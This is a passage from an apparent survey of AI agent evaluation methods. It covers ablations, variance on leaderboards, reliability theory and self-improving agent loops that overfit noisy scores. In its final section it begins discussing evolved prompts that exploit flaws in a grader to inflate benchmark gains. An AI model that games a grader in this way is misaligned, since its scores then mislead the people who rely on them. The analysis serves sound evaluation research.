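| None | 49.0% | 40.8% |
| Facts | 47.1% | 34.7% |
| Reflection | 58.8% | 49.0% |
| Both | 52.9% | 46.9% |

On WikiSQL, adding facts to reflection lowered pass@5 from 58.8% to 52.9%. The interaction between facts and reflection was about −4 points on WikiSQL and about +4 on WikiTQ, which is equivalent to two questions in each case. With reflection alone, the agent solved five new WikiSQL questions but failed two that it had solved without reflection, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). These scores are too noisy to show whether the two kinds of memory conflict.

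The agent's behaviour is better evidence. Without memory, it almost always began an attempt by listing the tables in the database. With stored facts, it skipped this step in 77% of later attempts on WikiSQL and 70% on WikiTQ. With both facts and reflections, it skipped the step in only 20% and 23%. Li and Tao found in the logs that the reflections contained step-by-step plans, which the agent followed while ignoring the stored facts.

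They also found that a memory's effect depended on how the agent searched for an answer. On 69 questions about a large knowledge graph, reflection raised the score by 1.4 points when the agent made five complete attempts and by 11.6 points when it used tree search, which scores partial attempts and extends the promising ones. The gains differed mainly because, without memory, tree search did worse than five complete attempts. With reflection, the agent scored about the same either way, at 33.3% and 34.8%. On WikiSQL, the gains were 9.8 and 11.8 points, so they hardly depended on the search method, though only the larger was statistically significant.

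*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer interaction, in almost the same pattern as the invented example. Its agent answers questions about characters in a simulated town. A user who asks where someone is may really want to know whether that person is free to talk, which the agent can only find out by using a tool. One component limits how many times the agent may use its tools, and the other gives hints about which tools to use. A judge scored how well each answer met the user's unstated need, from 0 to 1, for 100 questions with three runs each.

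| | No hints | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0.733 | 0.813 |
| Budget | 0.827 | 0.804 |

The hints and the budget each helped alone, but together they did slightly worse than either. The interaction is −0.103, much larger than the noise suggested by the study's p-values. The loss from adding hints to the budget is less certain, because its p-value of 0.02 was calculated as if the 300 results were independent, although each question appears three times. The version with only the budget also used the tools in a fixed order, while the version with neither component let the model choose. Some of the budget's apparent benefit may come from that order suiting the questions.

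The paper still presents the full agent as its main result but recommends the version with only the budget. The researchers added this ablation after reviewers questioned how the agent worked.

### Ablations that rest on a few tasks

Most ablations are smaller than these. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Huawei's openJiuwen team, 2026) describes a scaffold that operates desktop software and scored 93.5% with Claude Opus 5 on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified. The team then removed one group of features at a time and ran each reduced version once, on the kinds of task where the removed features seemed most relevant.

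| Removed | Tasks | Full agent | Reduced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before acting | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Checks after acting | 49 | 49 | 47 |
| Tracking of progress, with only the latest screenshot kept | 93 | 83.19 | 77.08 |

The first result rests on three tasks and the second on two. By McNemar's test, such splits would occur by chance 25% and 50% of the time if the versions were equally good. Even those figures overstate the evidence for the checks, because both subsets contained only tasks that the full agent had solved, so the reduced agent could only tie or lose. If the full agent solves some of those tasks only most of the time, it would probably have failed a few in a rerun as well.

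The agent lost two tasks when run without the later checks, but the openJiuwen team states that a difference of two tasks is within run-to-run variation. It also found that neither task had failed because a check was missing, and that the full agent had failed one of them in an earlier run.

The same ablation gives much better evidence about cost. Normally, the agent automatically receives a new picture of the window after each action. Without these automatic pictures, it asked to see the screen more often on all 39 tasks that got past the initial feasibility check. Such a consistent increase is very unlikely to be chance, even with one run. On the image-editing tasks, the estimated cost rose by 57%.

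The AURA project includes an ablation in which the grader's noise was larger than every effect. Li, Liu and colleagues removed components from an agent living through ordinary days in the town, with 50 questions per version and three runs:

| Removed | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tool lookups | +0.009 |
| Memory | +0.026 |
| Reflection | +0.005 |
| Memory and reflection | −0.028 |
| Everything | +0.022 |

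The judge's estimated noise is about ±0.03, so none of these changes is good evidence of a real effect. There is also little evidence that memory and reflection can replace each other, although removing either one alone seems harmless and removing both seems to hurt performance. This interaction is −0.059, but it combines four scores, so if each has a noise of ±0.03, the interaction has a noise of ±0.06.

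Even the bare model did as well as the full agent, which suggests that the test was too easy to need the components. These results therefore don't show that the components are useless. On a harder set of questions about the town, the full agent scored 0.64 and the bare model scored 0.07.

More runs don't help enough if the results vary widely. Xu and colleagues ran their portfolio agent five times with and without reflection. They present the difference, 2.13 against 1.68, as a 27% improvement, but their test gives p = 0.38. They also report that all eight changes they tried made the agent worse. But they had left several of those options out of the standard agent because the options lowered its score, so the selection favours the standard version.

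### Changes that travel with a component

Holding everything else fixed in an ablation is hard because a component often brings longer prompts, extra model calls or additional attempts. For instance, removing openJiuwen's checks before acting also removed instructions about particular applications that the agent would otherwise have received at the start. Two of the three tasks lost in this ablation failed because the agent did not follow a convention stated in those instructions. Removing progress tracking switched off five kinds of reminder and changed how many screenshots the model could see, so that ablation can't show which of these changes mattered.

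Extra attempts can be especially misleading. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each task has a pass@2 of 64%. A planner that triggered a second attempt after each failed test would appear to add 24 points, even if its plans didn't help.

Jarmak recommends extra versions of the agent, called control arms, that keep the accompanying change but leave out the component that is supposed to deserve the credit:

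| Component | What may come with it | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of written lessons | Any useful text from earlier work | The unedited record of that work |
| Search or another tool | Longer prompts, different instructions | The same prompt and limits without the tool |
| Planner or critic | Extra calls to the model | A direct call, and a direct call with one retry |
| Team of agents | More attempts and more tokens | One agent with the same budget |

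The retry must depend on something the agent could see in real use, such as a failed test. If the evaluator triggers the retry by checking the hidden answer, the control arm scores higher than it could in practice.

When the component is a memory, an arm with the unedited record shows whether rewriting experience into lessons adds anything beyond keeping it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) makes a similar comparison with agents trained on two puzzle games and a shopping task. Reflections alone scored 56.4 and 80.5 on the games and 92.8 on the shopping task. Full records alone scored 34.8, 69.5 and 89.3, so the reflections clearly added something on the games. Giving the agent both scored 55.9, 74.4 and 89.1, slightly worse than reflections alone. The researchers suggest that the shorter memory is more focused. Another arm, with reflections and irrelevant text as long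 as the records, would show whether the extra length or the content of the records caused the drop.

A component can also add help from another model. In the database experiments by Li and Tao, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the questions, but the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the facts and reflections. In a single attempt, Sonnet solved 76.5% of the WikiSQL questions and Haiku solved 39.2%. Some of the gain from reflection may therefore have come from Sonnet's advice rather than from remembering earlier attempts. Letting Haiku write its own reflections would separate the two effects.

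To give each version the same budget, an evaluator has to decide which resource to match. Two versions with the same number of model calls can use very different numbers of tokens, and two with the same number of tokens can differ in price. The count should cover everything the component uses, including failed calls and abandoned attempts. Matching can also be unfair, because planning may use so much of a fixed budget that the agent has too little left to finish the work. It seems best to report two comparisons. The first runs the component as it would run in practice and reports everything it uses, which is mostly what a buyer needs. The second matches budgets, which a researcher needs in order to claim that planning itself helps.

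Evaluators also need to check that the agent used the component. Jarmak describes a task that was chosen to test a tool, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool. Such tasks can't show whether the tool's results help, so Jarmak removes them from the comparison under a rule fixed in advance. Applying the rule to a separate trial run is safer. If an agent calls the tool only when it is stuck, keeping only the tasks where it called the tool in the main run would select runs that were already going badly.

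### Is one change at a time enough?

Jarmak defends changing one component at a time. Factorial experiments can measure interactions if the budget allows, but a series of single changes is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support. Single changes also require far fewer versions of the agent when there are many components. With five components, an engineer needs six versions, compared with 32 for a full factorial design. Engineers often need to know whether the agent about to ship would be worse without a particular component, and an ablation tests this directly.

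A single change can be more informative if the engineer compares the results task by task. Jarmak cites a study by Tank and Nama that compared agents with and without written skills over nearly 6,000 runs of office tasks. The best skills helped mainly by reducing failures on tasks the agent could already do, which the overall scores did not show.

A factorial design saves fewer runs when there are only a few components. With two components, it measures both main effects with a standard deviation of s from four runs. Changing one component at a time takes six runs, two for each of three versions, to be as precise. The two designs measure slightly different things, though, because a main effect is an average over versions that the engineer may not intend to use.

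Experiments that change one component at a time are least reliable when components can replace each other. Removing search from the full Lean agent lowered its score by only 1.75 points, but search would add about 12 points if the agent had to run without the compiler. An engineer could reasonably drop search to simplify the full agent, but the ablation result would no longer apply if the compiler were later removed.

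A reasonable compromise is to add each component to the bare agent and also remove each one from the full agent. With five components, this takes 12 versions. If a component's two effects differ by clearly more than the noise, it interacts with at least one other component, and the engineer can test all four combinations with the most likely one. If the two effects are similar, the component may still interact with others, because the difference between the effects has a standard deviation of 2s, which can hide an interaction, and because interactions with several components can cancel out.

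On balance, the defence seems right for decisions about one component in an agent that will otherwise stay the same. It doesn't extend to removing several components at once on the strength of separate ablations. An engineer should remove one and then repeat the other ablations. In the invented example, removing the planner raises the score from 41% to 44%. Removing memory as well would lower it to 40%, so the engineer would keep memory and end up with the best version. If the engineer removed memory first, the score would rise to 43%, and removing the planner next would lower it to 40%. The engineer would then miss the 44% version unless they also tried putting components back.

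## Variance analysis of public leaderboards

Few groups can afford to run every model in every scaffold, but public leaderboards already hold tens of thousands of results from many models and scaffolds. Nobody planned these results as an experiment. Researchers can still analyse them with *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for educational testing, to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and from that how well a ranking would hold up under other conditions.

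The theory applies to an exam in which several examiners mark every student. A strict examiner lowers all the marks without changing the students' order, but an examiner who likes one student's style can change it. On a leaderboard, models correspond to students, scaffolds to examiners, and tasks to exam questions.

### Dividing up the variance

Suppose that every model attempts the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds. The reliability of the resulting model ranking is

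reliability = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MS)/s + σ²(MTS)/(t × s)]

| Term | What it measures | What makes it shrink |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(M) | Differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds | Nothing, because this is what the ranking is meant to capture |
| σ²(MT) | Some models are unusually good at certain tasks | More tasks |
| σ²(MS) | Some models suit certain scaffolds | More scaffolds |
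| σ²(MTS) | Peculiarities of one model on one task in one scaffold, plus run noise | More tasks or more scaffolds |

The average difficulty of the tasks and the average quality of the scaffolds are left out because they shift every model's score equally. On a real leaderboard, they can also affect the ranking, because one model may have run only in a good scaffold and another only in a poor one.

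Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores that the models would average over all such tasks and scaffolds. If both are normally distributed, a leaderboard with a reliability of 0.67 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 80% of the time. With a reliability of 0.15, it does so about 63% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

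### Why more tasks reach a ceiling

Adding tasks shrinks the two terms divided by t toward zero but leaves σ²(MS)/s unchanged. More tasks alone therefore cannot raise reliability above σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MS)/s]. If σ²(M) and σ²(MS) are equal, this limit is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67 with two scaffolds and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.80 with four.

The next table sets both of those variances to 1, the model-task variance to 2 and the remaining variance to 10.

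| Scaffolds | 50 tasks | 500 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Running 50 tasks in four scaffolds takes 200 attempts per model and gives a reliability of 0.75. Running 500 tasks in two scaffolds takes 1,000 attempts and gives only 0.66.

There is no such ceiling for ranking whole agents. Differences between scaffolds, and the fit between a model and its scaffold, then count as part of what the ranking should capture:

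reliability = [σ²(M) + σ²(S) + σ²(MS)] / [σ²(M) + σ²(S) + σ²(MS) + (σ²(MT) + σ²(ST) + σ²(MTS))/t]

Every term counted as error is now divided by the number of tasks, so adding enough tasks will make the ranking as reliable as anyone wants.

### Agents and models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to two public datasets. The larger comes from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and has 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, counting a model with two reasoning-effort settings as two models. The Bayesian analysis uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. It starts with mild assumptions about the size of each variance and updates them using the data.

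| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking whole agents | Ranking models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
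| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking whole agents, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. The model ranking is least reliable on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on 300 live-website tasks, and most reliable on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks.

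Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the models would match if both used the same tasks. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. A plausible reason for the low figure is that, as Kapoor and colleagues found on that benchmark, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

The figures for models seem to describe a ranking made in a single scaffold, although the paper attributes them to the two or three scaffolds used for each benchmark. With many tasks, the agreement between two scaffolds approaches σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MS)], which is also the ceiling for a ranking from one scaffold. The published values for these two quantities on Online Mind2Web are almost the same, at 0.151 and 0.153, and the variance estimates for the other benchmarks are also consistent with a single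 scaffold. Averaging each model over two scaffolds would raise the ceiling to 0.27 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.33 to 0.49 on GAIA. HAL's model rankings could therefore be somewhat better than the table suggests wherever most models ran in both scaffolds.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

A regulator who asks whether a model exceeds 60% needs a reliable score, not just a reliable ranking. An easier set of tasks raises every score without changing the order, so the reliability formula for scores also counts variation in task difficulty and scaffold quality as error. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, score reliability stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they assumed. They advise against relying on absolute scores from HAL.

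Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a similar contrast when predicting full benchmark results from a subset of tasks, using data from seven HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0. For agents whose scaffold was absent from the fitting data, the best methods still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. But they explained only 65% of the variance in scores, compared with 90% when the fitting data could include other agents with the same scaffold. Ndzomga therefore suggests running only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. This saves money when ranking whole agents, but like any change to the tasks alone, it can't remove the model-scaffold interaction from a ranking of models.

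### Spreading the same tasks over more benchmarks

Many people read a leaderboard as evidence of how good a model is at agentic work in general. For that claim, a model's special strength on one benchmark is error, and testing on more benchmarks averages it out. Hardy and colleagues analysed all nine HAL benchmarks together and obtained these approximate variances in log-odds:

| Source | Variance | Divided by |
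|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.61 | – |
| Model and benchmark | 0.27 | Number of benchmarks |
| Model and scaffold | 0.13 | Number of scaffolds |
| Model, benchmark and scaffold | 0.30 | Both |

With one scaffold, one benchmark and so many tasks that task-level variation hardly matters, reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47. With nine benchmarks, it is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.03 + 0.13 + 0.03) = 0.76. The published projections, which include task-level variation, rise from about 0.44 to 0.75 with the total number of tasks held fixed. Even with unlimited benchmarks, reliability with one scaffold would not exceed 0.61/(0.61 + 0.13) = 0.82.

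The full set of HAL runs cost more than 47,000 dollars, but Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for 8,144 dollars. To check whether small samples preserve the ranking, they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all tasks, and the same model came first 83% of the time. This check measures agreement with the full ranking, which also contains errors.

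These projections leave out the work of setting up each benchmark and treat new benchmarks as equally informative, although in practice benchmarks differ a lot. When Hardy and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time, removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the estimated reliability most. Spreading tasks across benchmarks also suits only claims about general ability. A company that wants a model for fixing bugs should count a special strength at fixing bugs as part of what it is measuring, and would waste money on web-browsing tasks.

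The second dataset, Harbor-Index, gives some support to the advantage of breadth. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose its 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks partly for difficulty, starting from tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of attempts. Hardy and colleagues needed at least three tasks per benchmark, and only 13 of the benchmarks contributed that many. Estimated reliability fell when they required four or five, and they suspect that the selection of tasks is partly responsible.

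### Reliability depends on which agents are compared

All these coefficients compare error with the differences between members of a particular group. An exam that separates the students in a whole school year well may be useless for ranking the ten best, because their abilities are so close.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) measured this effect on 134 public SWE-bench Verified entries using KR-20, an older reliability coefficient based on how consistently the tasks separate the test takers.

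| Agents compared | KR-20 |
|---|---|
| All 134 | 0.994 |
| Top 50 | 0.940 |
| Top 20 | 0.722 |
| Top 10 | 0.475 |

The top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks could distinguish them. Among the top 30, McNemar's test found no significant difference between any agent and the next one down. Similarly, the high reliabilities for whole agents on HAL apply to the full range of agents on that leaderboard and don't mean that it can rank the best few.

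The choice of models also helps explain why another analysis gives scaffolds a much smaller role. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated each agent's ability and each task's difficulty together, then divided the variance in ability among the model, the scaffold and the particular combination:

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
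| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs with overlapping models and scaffolds | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is the least trustworthy. Of its 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, so we can't tell whether a high score came from the model or the scaffold. The second row includes only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran with at least two models. That leaves only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%.

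Bulut's variances imply that the ceiling for ranking models in a single scaffold is 5.11/(5.11 + 0.31) = 0.94 for the second row and 2.40/(2.40 + 0.10) = 0.96 for the third. On HAL, the pooled variances imply a ceiling of about 0.67 for a typical benchmark, if strength on that benchmark counts as part of what the ranking should capture. Both analyses use log-odds, so the variances are roughly comparable. The models in Bulut's data differ more from one another, and the interactions are smaller. The SWE-bench entries span three years of rapid progress, and a change of scaffold is less likely to reorder models that far apart than models of similar strength.

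Shi and colleagues also found that models mattered more than scaffolds. They ran eight models in two scaffolds each on 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task, and the range of average model effects was 5.2 times the range of average scaffold effects. But the models spanned GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide range of model effects was to be expected. Average scaffold effects can also hide interactions with the model, so the comparison provides little evidence about rankings.

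In the SWE-bench data, Liu and colleagues found significant interactions between model and scaffold in six of nine tests, after correcting for multiple tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores spanned 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, while only 8.8 points separated the top 30 agents. So the model can explain most of the variance across a whole leaderboard while the scaffold determines the order near the top.

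### What sparse data cannot separate

The variance estimates for HAL are based on few comparisons between scaffolds. Each benchmark had two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 in total appeared on only one benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of 13 models ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models did.

If no model had run in more than one scaffold, a good result could equally reflect the model or its fit with that scaffold. The Bayesian analysis would then put the ceiling for one scaffold at about 0.5, but only because its starting assumptions treat the two variances alike. The published ceiling for SWE-bench Verified Mini is 0.55, so it is very weak evidence about how much scaffolds matter on that benchmark.

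The intervals reflect part of this uncertainty. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the two benchmarks differ, but the exact figures mean little. Having few models causes the same problem. Gringras applied generalizability theory to five models in the safety experiment described earlier and got a reliability of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

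With data this sparse, even the estimation method affects the results. On USACO, models accounted for 4.9% of the variance in the Bayesian analysis but none in a standard non-Bayesian version of the same regression.

The intervals do not account for how the combinations of model and scaffold were chosen. The theory treats the scaffolds as a random sample of possible scaffolds, but most HAL benchmarks offered a choice between a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark. The variance between scaffolds mostly reflects that difference, and two scaffolds of the same kind might produce much closer results. Kapoor and colleagues also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. On public leaderboards, companies choose their own combinations and may submit only those that score well. For these reasons, neither Bulut nor Hardy and colleagues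 claim to measure the effect of replacing one scaffold with another.

Repeated runs were rare in the HAL data, so the analysis can't separate run noise from the three-way interaction of model, task and scaffold. If the noise is independent between tasks, this hardly affects the reliability estimates, because both are part of the same error term, whose effect shrinks as tasks are added. It does matter when deciding whether to repeat runs, because repetition reduces the noise but not the three-way interaction.

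A disturbance that affects a whole run is more harmful, because it can be mistaken for a poor fit between model and scaffold. The service errors that hit only some model-scaffold combinations in Starace's GAIA experiment would have had this effect. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose files wrongly marked most or all tasks as unsolved. Including them would have raised the variance for combinations from 0.29 to 1.67. Labels can also hide differences between scaffolds. Three SWE-bench entries with the same scaffold name and model solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, probably because the scaffold had changed between submissions.

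The HAL dataset also has a known fault. Hardy and colleagues list the τ-bench few-shot scaffold among its scaffolds, but Kapoor and colleagues had excluded it because it contained leaked test data. Its results could distort the estimates for τ-bench Airline, although the other eight benchmarks would be mostly unaffected.

To get better data without testing every combination of model and scaffold, Bulut recommends running each new model in one reference scaffold and a few strong models in each new scaffold, ideally with repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes close to this because its developers ran many models in their own scaffold, Terminus 2. For 25 models, Bulut found a correlation of 0.95 between ability in Terminus 2 and ability estimated only from other scaffolds.

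### A check against four outside benchmarks

Because a reliable ranking can still measure the wrong thing, Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with results from four benchmarks outside the analysis. For two of these, they first removed the related HAL benchmark and recalculated the estimates, so that the same tasks could not appear on both sides of the comparison. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

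| Outside benchmark | Models | Simple average of HAL scores | Estimated model ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The average rises from 0.46 to 0.79, which corresponds to ordering about 89% of pairs correctly instead of 73%. This is evidence that the estimates capture something about the models that carries over to other tasks and software, which a reliability coefficient alone cannot show.

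The advantage over the simple average is less certain. Three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models, and all four intervals for the difference include zero. The simple average is also a weak baseline, because models ran on different sets of benchmarks and a model that skipped the hard ones gets an inflated average. Correcting for benchmark difficulty alone might have produced much of the improvement.

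The check also does not test the reliability figures or the ceilings. Running the same models on the same tasks in several new scaffolds could test both, by showing whether the rankings agree as closely as Hardy and colleagues predict.

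## Repeated trials of agents that rewrite their own instructions

In the evaluations described so far, a measurement error leads to a wrong belief about an agent. Some developers now let a program use benchmark scores to change the agent, so an error can end up in the agent itself. The program works in a loop:

1. A *proposer*, usually a language model, reads records of the agent's attempts and writes a new prompt, skill (a page of instructions for some kind of work), memory or piece of scaffold code.
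2. The changed agent attempts a set of tasks.
3. A *selector* keeps the change if the score rose, and the next round starts from the winner.

The model itself stays the same. Researchers call this agent evolution, or harness evolution when the loop edits the scaffold as a whole.

Picking the best of several noisy scores favours those that noise has raised, and the loop does this in every round. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a simple case. If a change lowers the true score by 2 points and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 2 points, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the apparent gain averages about 1 point, and the selector keeps the harmful change and records it as progress.

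A lucky score can also block later improvements, because new candidates must beat it to be accepted. In one experiment in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a single unusually high score led the selector to reject the next eight candidates. The researchers' remedy is to score each accepted version again before judging the next one. In another experiment, three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 at selection, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when scored again.

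### Noise in one version and differences between versions

Two developers who start the same loop from the same agent will usually end up with different agents. This section calls one complete pass through the loop, from the original agent to the final version, a *trial*. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate two kinds of variation:

- **σ** is the standard deviation of the score when the same version runs again. It is the noise floor of that version.
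- **τ** is the standard deviation of the versions' true average scores across independent trials.

If a trial's final version runs only once, its score has a variance of τ² + σ². To separate the two terms, the researchers repeat the trial several times and score each final version M times. The variance of the scores within each version gives σ². The versions' average scores have a variance of τ² + σ²/M, so subtracting σ²/M gives τ².

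A company deciding whether to ship an existing version needs to worry only about σ, which it can average out with more runs. A researcher who claims that one method of evolution beats another must also account for τ, since each new trial produces a new version. With GPT-5.4 nano on a spreadsheet benchmark, a method called AHE had a σ of 1.9 points and a τ of 12.2. Scoring one of its final versions a hundred times would give a precise estimate of that version's performance but very little information about what the next trial would produce.

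### Seven methods and 1,030 trials

Zeng and colleagues tested four methods that edit text and three that edit the scaffold. GEPA evolves prompts, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill evolve skills, and ReasoningBank builds a memory. HarnessLens edits instructions and tool descriptions, while Meta-Harness and AHE also rewrite code. The experiment used six models and four benchmarks, though the more expensive combinations ran on only three models. Most combinations had eight trials, and each final version ran 8 or 16 times on tasks that the editing loop had not used. The experiment included 1,030 trials and more than 2.1 million test attempts.

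The researchers then compared this variation with the leads that nine papers on agent evolution had published. Across 171 results, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads ran from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results came with an error bar, and only six averaged over more than one trial. The power formula given earlier, with τ² + σ² as the variance, shows how many trials of each method it would take to confirm a true lead of 3.4 points:

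| Benchmark | Trials per method, one run of each final version | Trials per method, many runs of each final version | Chance that one trial per method finds the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 | 3 | 33% |

A random guess would pick the best of the four text methods 25% of the time. Confirming a 1.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench would take 181 trials of each method.

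The third column shows where repeated scoring helps. On Terminal-Bench, σ accounts for most of the variance, so researchers can run each final version many times instead of running most of the extra trials. On OfficeQA and ALFWorld, τ is large enough that they still need several trials.

The 33% for Terminal-Bench needs careful interpretation, because the "best" method there is the one with the highest average over eight trials, and the averages are close. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, GEPA averaged 73.5%, Trace2Skill 72.7% and ReasoningBank 71.9%, while the original agent scored 72.4%. Single trials may rank these methods badly mainly because the methods perform almost equally well.

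### Did the loop have anything better to choose?

An agent might fail to improve because the proposer never writes a useful skill or because the selector can't identify the useful ones. Zeng and colleagues think the selector is usually the bottleneck. To test the proposer alone, they had it write 100 skills after studying ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried every skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks.

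The estimated success rate of the best of K randomly drawn skills, chosen separately for each task, rose from 49.2% with one skill to 61.8% with all 100. The same calculation on simulated skills of equal quality reached 58.4%, so most of the rise comes from picking the highest of many noisy estimates. The remaining 3.4 points suggest that the skills differed in quality, although this figure ranges from 2.2 to 6.4 under other assumptions about how much skills vary.

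The best single skill succeeded on 57.5% of attempts, 8.3 points above the average skill, but chance could explain that lead. Each skill had 160 attempts, which gives its score a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so the highest score among 100 equally good skills could easily be 8 points above the average.

To test the selector, the researchers used another 100 skills and 11 tasks. They gave each selector only the first one or two attempts with a skill and used the remaining attempts to check its choice. No selector did better than chance at picking the better of two skills. Choosing by the score of one attempt was right 49.7% of the time, and SkillOpt-Lite's and GEPA's own rules were right 48.6% of the time with two attempts. Three kinds of judge, which read the full record of an attempt, were right 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

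So little information is likely to produce poor results. If one skill succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, then after a single attempt with each, the better skill is ahead 30% of the time, behind 20% of the time and tied 50% of the time. A selector that breaks ties at random therefore picks the better skill 55% of the time. With 16 attempts each, it would do so about 72% of the time. The test also seems harder than the choice in a real loop, where the selector averages over many tasks.

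Zeng and colleagues also ran SkillOpt-Lite with 16 validation attempts per task instead of one, which is a more direct test of the hypothesis. The average final test score across trials rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the score of the best final version rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. So the proposer did write better skills, and more careful scoring identified some of them.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports a task in which better prompt selection would have gained almost nothing. In 12 trials of prompt optimization for detecting toxic text in several languages, the loop seemed to have discarded prompts 0.021 better than the ones it returned. When the researchers chose the best prompt on one half of the test data and scored it on the other half, the apparent loss became −0.001, and the interval ruled out a loss above 0.011.

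### Gains that disappear when someone scores again

Zeng and colleagues also followed whole trials of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on Terminal-Bench, eight trials of each method with each of two models. Each version attempted each of 18 validation tasks once during evolution, and the researchers later ran every version eight more times on the same tasks.

The agents gained 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores recorded inside the loop, but their change on the new scores was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Luck can explain this gap. The noise floor on the 53 test tasks was about 4 points, which implies about 7 points on 18 tasks, and the best of several scores with that much noise will often be 7 or 8 points too high. A difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, because the tasks were the same.

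The trials also diverged. All started from the same agent, so τ began at zero, and by the last round it had risen to between 2 and 5 points. When selection is close to random, each round changes the agent in a random direction, so separate trials end with different agents.

Other data fit this pattern less precisely. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well models improve scaffolds, the final version's test score was lower than the best validation score in 115 of 162 trials. The test used different tasks from validation, so some of the drop may come from that difference.

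### Why a grader's flaw is easier to find than an improvement

Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks with three models. From the evolved prompts and skills, they picked the one instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain and added it as a single rule to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, that rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

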